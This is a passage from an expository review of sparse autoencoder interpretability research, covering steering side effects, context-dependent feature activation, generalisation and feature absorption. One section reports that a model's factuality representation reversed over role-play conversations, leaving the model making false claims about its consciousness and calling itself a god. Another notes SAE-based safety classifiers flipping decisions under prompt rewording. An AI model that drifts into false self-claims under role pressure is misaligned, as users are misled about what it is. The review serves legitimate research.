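| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 3 | 530 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Almost no feature of either kind had one consistent direction. The share was slightly higher among the pointer-like features (1.3%) than among the value-like ones (between 0.1% and 1.2%), but that 1.3% is three features, too few to support a conclusion. The effects stayed within a few dimensions for 14% to 36% of the value-like features, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish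 in another, depending on the wording.

The total of 239 overstates the number of distinct pointer-like features, because a feature selected in several tasks is counted once for each. It also includes 57 from the translation task.

Features with scattered effects can still matter a great deal. Hoang and colleagues removed all nine TopK features selected for Word Content, none of which had one consistent direction, and the model's accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the comparison features in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, although for copying with the ReLU SAE it fell only to 95.7%. These figures are for whole sets, so they don't show that every feature in a set was needed.

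### How far the result reaches

These results come from one layer of one fairly small model. Hoang and colleagues removed features but never strengthened them, and they looked only at contexts in which the features were already active. They describe their thresholds as rules for reporting, not universal constants, and a feature with a mean cosine of 0.75 would have failed a test that one with 0.80 passed. They also warn against extending claims about the classified patterns to the undefined cases, which are the largest group in every row of the table. The undefined features failed the test for one direction, but their effects may have a pattern that the method doesn't look for.

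The test is also strict because it uses the whole vocabulary. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "France" by 1 in every context and also changes 10,000 other logits by 0.02 each, with signs that vary randomly between contexts. The consistent part of the effect has a squared length of 1 and the random part has a squared length of 10,000 × 0.02² = 4, so the cosine between its effects in two contexts is about 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The feature would fail the test by a wide margin, even though "it promotes the word France" would describe its effect well. This may be why the result looks so much worse than that of Liu and Deng, who followed only each feature's main token and tested only features whose decoder directions pointed to a clear group of tokens.

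Very small effects could also be a problem. The method scales every effect to the same length before comparing directions, and drops only those that are practically zero. In the check that Hoang and colleagues describe, the model ran in a low-precision number format, so rounding errors could make up much of a tiny effect and make its direction look random. Repeating the comparison with only the larger effects would show how much this matters.

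The logits are also computed after the last layer. Hoang and colleagues note that a feature might have a simple, regular effect a layer or two later that spreads out only in subsequent layers. Measuring the effects layer by layer could show where they stop being regular.

### Adding a feature where it is normally off

Steering often switches a feature on in contexts where it would normally be inactive. Duan (2026) included such contexts in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, which covers 300 SAE features in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's direction, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were drawn at random, and some activated it weakly or not at all. Duan used 16 passages of each type in three of the models.

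Duan measured stability as the average cosine between each effect and the mean effect, ignoring the sign. This gives higher values than comparing the effects in pairs, since each effect is part of the mean. For the invented network's two real contexts, the mean effect is (1, 1) and the stability is 0.71, even though the effects are perpendicular. With 48 perpendicular effects of equal length, the stability would be 0.14.

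For features that Duan had selected as likely to steer well or badly, stability on new passages was between 0.8 and 0.9 in Pythia, between 0.5 and 0.6 in GPT-2, and only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. The low scores in the two larger models could mean that the effect of adding a feature depended almost entirely on the passage, but they could also reflect the strength of the addition. Duan used the same strength in every model, and activation vectors vary greatly in length, so the same addition could be a large change in one model and a negligible one in another. The scores also combine all types of passage, so they don't show whether effects agreed better where the feature was naturally active.

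### Predicting side effects beforehand

Running every feature through many contexts takes a lot of compute, so Duan mainly asked whether measurements that need less compute could identify in advance the features with consistent effects across contexts. Duan trained a linear model to predict the results from these measurements, which included how similar a feature's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, how often the feature fires together with others, and how large an effect its direction would have on the logits if it bypassed the later layers.

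For features left out of the training, the predicted and true rankings correlated at 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of stability that counts opposite effects as disagreement, and at 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of other features disturbed in a later layer. These predictions were much better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires. No single predictor was best everywhere. In GPT-2, features with close neighbours in the dictionary disturbed more features in the later layer, while in Llama the size of features' direct effect on the logits best predicted how many they disturbed.

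Duan then used the predictions to pick 25 to 32 features expected to steer cleanly and an equal number expected to steer badly, and tested both groups on new text. In the table, side effects are the number of later features that moved noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. These values can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Stability, expected clean | Stability, expected bad | Side effects, expected clean | Side effects, expected bad |
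|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The differences in stability and side effects were both statistically significant only in GPT-2. In Pythia the selection improved stability, and in Llama it reduced side effects by about a quarter. In Gemma it reduced side effects slightly, but the supposedly clean features were, if anything, less stable. Someone using this method on a new model could expect some benefit but would not know in advance whether it would be better stability or fewer side effects.

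A feature that is easy to steer with may also have more side effects. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to add a feature before the model's refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less strength, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55. They suggest that adding one such feature also partly adds its neighbours, some of which promote the same behaviour. If so, these features need less strength because of the same overlap that was associated with more side effects in GPT-2. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so nobody has yet tested for both effects in one set of features.

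Predicting which other behaviours will change, and in which direction, is a harder problem. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using directions built by contrasting prompts that express a behaviour, such as thoroughness, with prompts that suppress it. These directions are not SAE features, but they are added to the activations in the same way. Across three models and 67 behaviours, 33% to 50% of the effects that steering one behaviour had on another were statistically significant.

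The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that the effects, unlike similarity, are not symmetrical. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how later layers transform a direction. They fitted a single matrix W on ordinary text, without steering, to predict the activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer. They also trained a linear probe for each behaviour. Steering along a direction v should then change a behaviour in proportion to how far Wv points along that behaviour's probe. For the 10% of effects they predicted to be strongest, they got the sign right 68% to 78% of the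 time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

The matrix W serves the same purpose as the Jacobian in the local approximation, but it is the same for every context. Its success suggests that the later layers respond to a direction somewhat consistently, at least on average over many prompts. This is compatible with the scattered effects in Gemma-2-2B, because the average effect can be predictable even when individual effects are not.

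### What labels predicted about steering

People who steer with a labelled feature usually rely on the label to predict what will change. Anthropic had shown that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The company's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early large-scale test of whether labels predict effects, and it covered 29 of the same model's features related to social bias and politics. The researchers varied each feature's strength from −5 to 5, a range in which the model's general knowledge stayed largely intact, and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias and political opinion.

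Some effects matched the labels. Strengthening a feature labelled as a pro-life and anti-abortion stance increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it did not seem to fire on text about immigration. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Strengthening a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. The researchers concluded that there is a "disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior".

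Some of these surprises look less strange on closer inspection. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender-bias feature at 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. The feature apparently made the model draw on gender stereotypes, which fits its label but leads to a higher bias score. We can't tell from a label that names a topic whether strengthening the feature will produce more bias or more criticism of bias.

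The link between abortion and immigration also appeared without steering. When Durmus and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it that it generally supported abortion rights. The model seems to have learned that the two opinions often go together. This association, rather than a wrong label, may explain the feature's effect on immigration answers, but someone who had read only the activating examples would still not have expected that effect.

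The study covered only 29 features out of millions, and its multiple-choice scores were noisy. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) later tested labels on many more real inputs in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, by steering a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They chose features whose labels had scored well on new examples and added each one while the model wrote reports for 7,906 real X-ray studies. A language model then judged whether the labelled content had changed and whether anything else had.

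Changes outside a feature's label were more common than changes that matched it. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. In about 35% of cases across all features, nothing changed. A feature labelled as immediate telephone notification of findings had a high label score of 0.86, but strengthening it changed other content in more than half of the reports and almost never added a notification. In one report, it added mentions of a collapsed lung and a second collection of fluid.

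The telephone feature may also reflect things that often occur together. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings, and a collapsed lung can be one. The label could accurately describe where the feature fires even if the feature itself is closer to "something urgent". Bouzid and colleagues describe such changes as unrelated to the label, but one report isn't enough to tell whether they are. A direct test would be to count how often the feature added urgent findings compared with harmless ones.

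The results probably understate the successes somewhat. If a report already mentions fluid around the lungs, strengthening the feature for that fluid should change nothing, and the judge would record no effect. Still, this doesn't explain why so much other content changed.

### Seeing the effect in a picture

In these studies the effects mostly served to check labels that already existed. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used them as evidence about what a feature means. Their method takes a real photograph, changes one SAE feature in an image encoder, and turns the altered activations back into a picture with a separate decoder. To limit reconstruction error, they keep the original activations and add only the difference that the feature makes. At each image patch, the new activation vector is

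h + (γ − 1)·z·d,

where z is the feature's activation there and γ sets how much to strengthen or weaken it. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 3 it is three times as strong. They change only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation.

One feature's strongest examples showed birds with pale tails, many of them in flight, so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, its position or flying. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature for a photograph of a bird, the tail became whiter and the rest of the bird stayed much the same. Unlike a white image, the photograph already contained a tail for the feature to act on.

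They tested 1,000 features to find out whether such pictures help. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, received some evidence about a feature and then had to pick which of two similar photographs activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Photographs and encoder | Strong examples | Strong examples and altered pictures | Strong and weak examples | All three |
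|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| North American birds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB birds, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB birds, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

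Adding the altered pictures to the other evidence improved accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on birds and cars, where the features concern fine details. Adding examples that activate the feature weakly helped considerably more and needs no intervention. On ImageNet, whose categories are broader, the altered pictures made almost no difference for one encoder and lowered accuracy for the other, by 3.3 points when the evaluator saw no weak examples. Gu and colleagues point out that the higher-activating image is easier to identify on ImageNet, which would explain a smaller benefit but not the drop in accuracy.

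The test is to pick which photograph activates the feature more, so it measures how well the altered pictures explain activation, not whether they predict the feature's effect on a classifier's decisions. The decoder is a separate model trained to produce images, and some of what appears in a picture may come from it, as with the learned priors in feature visualisation. Gu and colleagues also found that strengthening or weakening a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so an altered picture often doesn't cleanly show the intended change.

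### Whether a varying effect means a varying meaning

A copying feature should have different effects in different prompts, since it has to promote a different word in each. Hoang and colleagues found pointer-like features using tasks designed so that the correct answer changed from prompt to prompt. Any feature that is active throughout such a task and supports the correct answer will therefore have varying effects, so the low agreement they found partly results from how they chose the features.

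In the invented network, the similarity between the feature's effects depends on how we describe the outputs. The effects in the two real contexts were (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0. Suppose that A is the correct answer in the first context and B in the second. If we list the change in the correct answer first and the change in the other answer second, both effects become (2, 0) and their cosine is 1, even though the network is the same. The feature raises a different unit in each context, but that unit is the correct answer both times. The blank context has no correct answer, so we can't describe the outputs this way there.

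Accuracy is a measurement of the second kind because it counts whichever answer is correct for each input. The nine Word Content features could therefore have scattered effects on the logits and still be responsible for most of the model's success. Four of the five TopK features selected for copying were also among the nine selected for Word Content, as expected if they support an operation that both tasks need.

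However, the evidence doesn't show which operation that is. The feature could be active throughout these prompts because it looks up earlier words, detects a pattern to follow, or responds to the layout just before an answer. Removing the feature could lower accuracy in any of these cases. To tell them apart, a researcher could keep the layout and change the task, or change the word to be copied and check whether the feature's effect moves to the new word.

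Labellers can also too easily defend a label by redescribing the effects after seeing them. With enough freedom, they could fit almost any set of logit changes to some description of a context-dependent job. "Promotes the word that followed this phrase earlier" is a strong claim only if the labeller uses it to predict the effect in new prompts before seeing the results. For the telephone feature, "adds urgent findings" would have to pass the same kind of test.

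Many of the features Hoang and colleagues examined may not have a description of either kind. Most of the value-like features were diffuse or undefined, even though the search selected them for carrying a fixed kind of fact. Some may have a consistent function that nobody has identified, some may contribute a little to many computations, and some may be products of the SAE's training that the model doesn't use as units. Low agreement between effects is compatible with all three possibilities.

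## Testing whether a feature fires for the same thing in new settings

A feature's effects matter only when it fires, so its label also has to predict when that will happen. On new inputs, the label can fail in three ways. The feature may fire for something else, as the "coffee" feature did for coffins. It may not fire when the thing named in its label is present. Or something irrelevant nearby, such as an extra sentence at the start of a prompt, may switch it on or off.

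Top-activating examples rarely reveal these failures, so researchers also test whether a feature still fires when the same content appears in a different context, or when the same concept appears in a different kind of input.

### Shifting an image by one patch

Attention in an image encoder mixes information between patches of the picture, so a feature active on a dog's ear could be responding to the ear or to the rest of the picture. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured how much the location of a feature's activity depends on the surroundings in *Beyond Semantics*. They studied SAE features in the last layer of three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

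They resize a picture so that it is one patch wider and taller than the model accepts. Then they cut two crops from it, one starting in the top left corner and the other one patch further down and to the right. Most patches appear in both crops with exactly the same pixels. Only their position in the frame and a strip of patches along the edges differ. For each feature, Ro and colleagues take the five images that activate it most, map its activation over the shared patches in both crops, and scale each map so that it adds up to 1. The contextual dependency score is then the average over the five images of

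EMD(M₁, M₂) / D.

M₁ and M₂ are the two maps, and D is the diagonal of the shared grid. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance activation has to move to turn one map into the other.

Suppose the shared grid is 13 by 13 patches, so D is about 18.4, and all of a feature's activation is on one patch. If it stays on that patch in the second crop, the score is 0. If it moves to a patch three columns and four rows away, the distance is 5 and the score is 5 / 18.4 ≈ 0.27. If only half of it moves there, the score is about 0.14.

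Most features scored close to 0, but each model had a separate group with higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a cut-off between the two groups for each model. The cut-offs differ, so the shares in the table are not strictly comparable.

| CLIP model | Cut-off | Features in the dictionary | Above the cut-off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 0.14 | 24,576 | 7,247 | 29% |
| L/14 | 0.20 | 32,768 | 4,881 | 15% |
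| L/14-336px | 0.13 | 32,768 | 10,445 | 32% |

Low-scoring features behaved like detectors for a particular object or visual detail. High-scoring features were active mainly on outlier tokens, which are patches with unusually long activation vectors, often in plain background. Earlier research found that these patches lose much of their local detail and hold information about the whole image instead. A shift of one patch made the outliers appear elsewhere. Ro and colleagues found the same two groups of features in three other families of image encoder.

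A feature with a high score can still have a correct label. A feature for kitchens might fire on a bare wall in one crop and on the floor in the other, yet never fire outside kitchens. Its label would be wrong only if it named what was visible at the active patch. Some of the high-scoring features Ro and colleagues looked at fired on related images, while others had top examples with little in common.

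A low score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Scaling each map to sum to 1 removes its overall strength, so a feature that fires half as strongly everywhere in the second crop still scores 0. And the surroundings change very little between crops, so a dog feature could easily pass without being tested on a dog in an unfamiliar place.

### Features that fire away from their cause

When a feature fires in an unexpected place, a labeller can ask which part of the picture caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace an activation back through the sparse autoencoder and the encoder's layers to estimate how much each patch of the picture contributed to it. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

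One example is a CLIP feature labelled "Despair". In one picture, its strongest activation is on the floor in the background, but the attribution map highlights some spilled pills. The feature fires only when the picture contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch would see a floor. Hiding the inactive patches helped earlier to stop labellers from naming birds instead of branches, but it would make things worse here because it could hide the pills and the face.

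To check the maps, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original, most important first. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by credit than when they ranked them by how active the feature was at each patch. This held in every layer they tested, and ranking by credit had a small advantage even for features that fire in the same place as their cause.

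Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the map. Few features before layer 9 were non-local in this way, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Examples from the later layers include features for "knight in armour" and "three". Because they inspected only 100 features per layer, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be from about 8% to 22%. They also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

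The 14% is close to the 15% of features above the cut-off in the same type of CLIP model, but the two figures measure different things. "Despair", for example, could fire on the same piece of floor in both crops and get a low contextual dependency score. Neither figure measures the share of wrong labels, but both suggest that a noticeable minority of features in late layers depend on something outside the patches where they fire.

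### Adding text around an unchanged sentence

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) ran a similar test on eight language models, using 27 public SAEs and 1,000 prompts such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They changed each prompt in six ways and recorded which features were active at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same. The overlap in the table is the intersection over union of the features active before and after the change. If 50 features are active each time and 28 are shared, the overlap is 28 / 72 ≈ 0.39.

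| Change | Example | Overlap | Original features that went silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles, to be ignored, comes first | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction | "Restate and answer this same request:" comes first | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format | "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
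| Word replaced | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |

The sentence's content changes only in the last row, which has the highest overlap. Adding a sentence about a window changed the active features much more than changing who bought the tickets did.

Much of this change may be harmless. Language models need to track context, so a feature for the opening sentence of a document should stop firing when another sentence comes first. The count also treats all non-zero activations alike, so it includes weak features that are close to switching off anyway. Mei and Ma did not compare the changes with labels, so we can't tell from their results how often, say, a jazz feature stopped firing even though the jazz concert was still in the text.

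In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, blocking attention to the added context reduced the response of the most affected features to between 5% and 10% of its original size. This suggests that the features changed because attention brought in information from the added text, not merely because the sentence came later in the prompt.

Some of the changes were also predictable. Mei and Ma selected features that had repeatedly moved in one direction under a given type of change. On new variants, 95% of the responses went the same way, compared with 76% for features drawn at random from the same candidates. A labeller could therefore find that a feature weakens whenever a prompt is put in a wrapper, and note this in the label. If the label omits this, a classifier that uses the feature can make mistakes. Two safety classifiers that Mei and Ma built on SAE features reversed between 4.2% and 9.5% of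 their decisions when the prompts changed in these ways.

### Factuality over a conversation

Context can also reverse what a direction appears to represent. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction for factuality in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They found this direction by training a probe, so it is not an SAE feature. They gave the model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained the probe on the activations at the answer word to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

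The probe gives each answer a score φ, which is higher the more factual the answer appears. Lampinen and colleagues summarise a set of questions by the margin

Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores change places, it adds −3. A negative total means that the direction now ranks the answers the wrong way round.

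Lampinen and colleagues' first experiment used a prompt in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. By the end of the prompt, the factual and non-factual answers to new questions had swapped places along the probe's direction. The simplest explanation is that the probe had found the answer the model was supposed to give, rather than the factual one. For all later experiments, they therefore included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data, so that it had to find a direction that separates facts from falsehoods in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

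They then had the model read two existing conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each turn, they tested general questions and questions about the conversation's topic. The margin stayed roughly the same for the general questions but became negative for the topical ones in both conversations. An answer such as "No" to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) moved from the factual side to the non-factual side.

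The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

Further experiments narrowed down the cause:

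- The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it doesn't depend on making the model read somebody else's words.
- It was much weaker after science fiction stories, including one in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. Reading about a topic is therefore not enough.
- When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. A lasting change in what the model knows would not do that.
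- The results were similar in every layer where the probe worked, from about a third of the way through the model. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing. Consistent with this, when they added a turn in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin for the chakra questions moved partway back towards the correct answers. The margin for general questions also fell, even though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly, so changes along the direction don't always match changes in the model's behaviour.

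Whether the direction has changed its meaning depends on how one describes it. "True" stops fitting after the chakras conversation, but "what the current speaker would consider true" might fit throughout. Training on opposite-day prompts rules out the idea that the direction tracks the expected answer, but not this second description, because a speaker playing a game of opposites still knows the facts. A researcher who tested the probe only on short factual questions couldn't tell the two descriptions apart, because both predict the same results there.

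Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, some of them chosen to be extreme, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. They argue that their results also undermine the usual assumption that an SAE feature means the same thing throughout a text. They did not test SAE features, but an SAE takes the same activations as input, so a feature that pointed along the direction they studied would reverse too.

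### Moving a concept to another domain

These tests kept most of the wording fixed. A harder test is to keep an abstract concept the same and change everything else. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used five datasets to do this with answerability, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question.

| Dataset | Answerable example | Unanswerable example | Test examples |
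|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A question whose answer is in the passage | A question about a date that the passage doesn't give | 1,800 |
| IDK | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where are the deaths? | A passage mentions an arrest. Where was it? | 484 |
| BoolQ | *Grey's Anatomy* gets a fifteenth season. Is season 14 the last? | A passage paired with a question from a similar example | 2,000 |
| Equations | n = 53, v = 90. What is n / v? | n = 17, u = 38. What is n × t? | 2,000 |
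| Celebrities | How old is Gerard Butler? | How old is Tania Scott (a made-up name)? | 600 |

Heindrich and colleagues took features from public SAEs for two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. Each SAE had about 131,000 features. They used 2,000 SQuAD questions to find the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions at the last token. They fitted a scale and a threshold for each of these features, then applied them unchanged to the other datasets. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on the model's full activation vectors, using the same 2,000 questions.

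On new SQuAD questions, the best features in the later layer were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The probes had a built-in advantage because their training adjusts a weight for every entry of the vector. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse in the earlier layer.

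When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%, so the failures did not come from a lack of suitable features. But in the earlier layer, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from the ones they had found with SQuAD. Combining up to five features gave higher accuracy than the best single feature on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets. Starting the search from BoolQ instead of SQuAD made most results considerably worse, probably because BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all of one kind.

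They also reworded the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways, which made no difference to the features or the probes. Mei and Ma's wrappers changed about half of the active features, but a particular feature can be among those that don't change. The features that passed this test still failed in other domains.

The study leaves open whether Gemma 2 has a single representation of answerability. Recognising that a variable has no value, that a passage lacks a date and that a name is unfamiliar may be three separate abilities that people describe with one word. If so, a feature found on SQuAD is a good feature for something narrower, such as missing information in a passage, rather than a faulty answerability feature. As with neuron 221 in BERT, one dataset can support a label that is much too broad.

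Probes don't generalise reliably either. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten of them on different random samples of SQuAD questions. The probes pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A single comparison between a probe and a feature on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence for either. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the field needs better ways to predict which features will generalise.

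### Feature absorption

A feature sometimes fails to fire where it should because of how SAEs learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined features for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is always known. They found features that seemed to detect a letter but failed to fire on particular words that start with that letter, for no reason visible in the words themselves.

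Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a unit vector s and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit vector t. The activation vector is s for most words that start with S, and s + t for "short". An SAE with two features could represent these activations in two ways.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | s and t | s and (s + t)/√2 |
| Activations on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
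| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct every vector perfectly, but SAE training also penalises total activation, so it favours absorption. The encoder can produce absorption by reading the general feature along s − t, which gives 1 for most S words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". If "short" makes up 5% of S words, the general feature misses that 5%. It never fires on a word that starts with another letter, so its precision is still perfect and the missed words don't show up in its top examples.

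Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about 16,000 features. Feature 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1-score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of that for feature 6510, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

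To see whether this contribution mattered, the researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and ablated one feature at a time. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had much effect. So the model still had and used the information about the letter, but the SAE had included it in the feature for the word "short".

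An experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four known directions. When each direction occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general direction into the more specific one but still recovered the other two perfectly. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation.

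To measure how common absorption is, they collected words that the letter features missed but a probe classified correctly. They counted a word as a case of absorption if ablating one feature had a much larger effect than ablating any other, and that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate was above zero in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and it was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several features together absorb the letter feature or where the letter feature fires weakly. The method also can't be used in the last third of Gemma-2-2B's layers, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another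 token.

Letter features in very sparse dictionaries rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Using denser dictionaries reduced the misses but made the features fire on more wrong words. No dictionary had letter features as accurate as the probe.

### Attempts to prevent absorption

The worked example suggests one remedy, which is to make each feature read along the same direction that it writes. The general feature would then read along s and get 1 for "short", so it would fire. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* confirms that tying the encoder to the decoder like this prevents absorption in small artificial cases. But it also raises total activation, so the dictionary becomes less sparse. The same post describes partial absorption, in which the general feature sometimes fires weakly and sometimes not at all, and reports that absorption can occur even if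 the specific feature occasionally appears without the general one.

Another proposal gives the decoder a separate correction for each token, so that features don't have to store facts about individual words. Readers pointed out in an online discussion of *A is for Absorption* that this would help only when the absorbing feature represents a single token. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* argues that absorption comes from rewarding sparsity at all when features form a hierarchy, and gives a proof sketch for a simplified SAE. Later designs therefore try to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. One of them, *Tree SAE* (2026), uses Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests in its evaluation.

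A labeller who can't retrain the SAE can still look for absorption. If the concept is easy to recognise in text, such as a word's first letter, a probe or even a simple search can find the inputs where the feature should have fired but didn't. The labeller can then add the features that fired there instead to the label. There is no such list of inputs for a concept like dishonesty, so these gaps would be hard to notice.

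### Dictionaries trained on different data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAE features are not mostly accidents of training, although absorption and the answerability results might suggest they are. They assume that a model builds every activation vector from a fixed set of atoms, each with its own direction, and uses only a few atoms for any one input. They prove that such a description is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any smaller dictionary that also described the activations exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

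Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so the more useful theorem concerns which ones they recover. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m then recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant. Suppose that each input contains one of five atoms, with shares of 60%, 25%, 8%, 5% and 2%, and that C is 2. For a dictionary of size 2, T is 15%, so the theorem guarantees only the first atom. For size 3, T is 7%, and the second atom is guaranteed too. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.

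Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different data, such as Wikipedia-based datasets and others, 26% to 59% of the features matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, had a median match rate of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so the overlap between SAEs is not just a result of the datasets being similar.

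The theory also predicts that general features lost to more specific ones will return once the dictionary is large enough. The table shows how often the feature for inputs beginning with "a" fired on four groups of such inputs.

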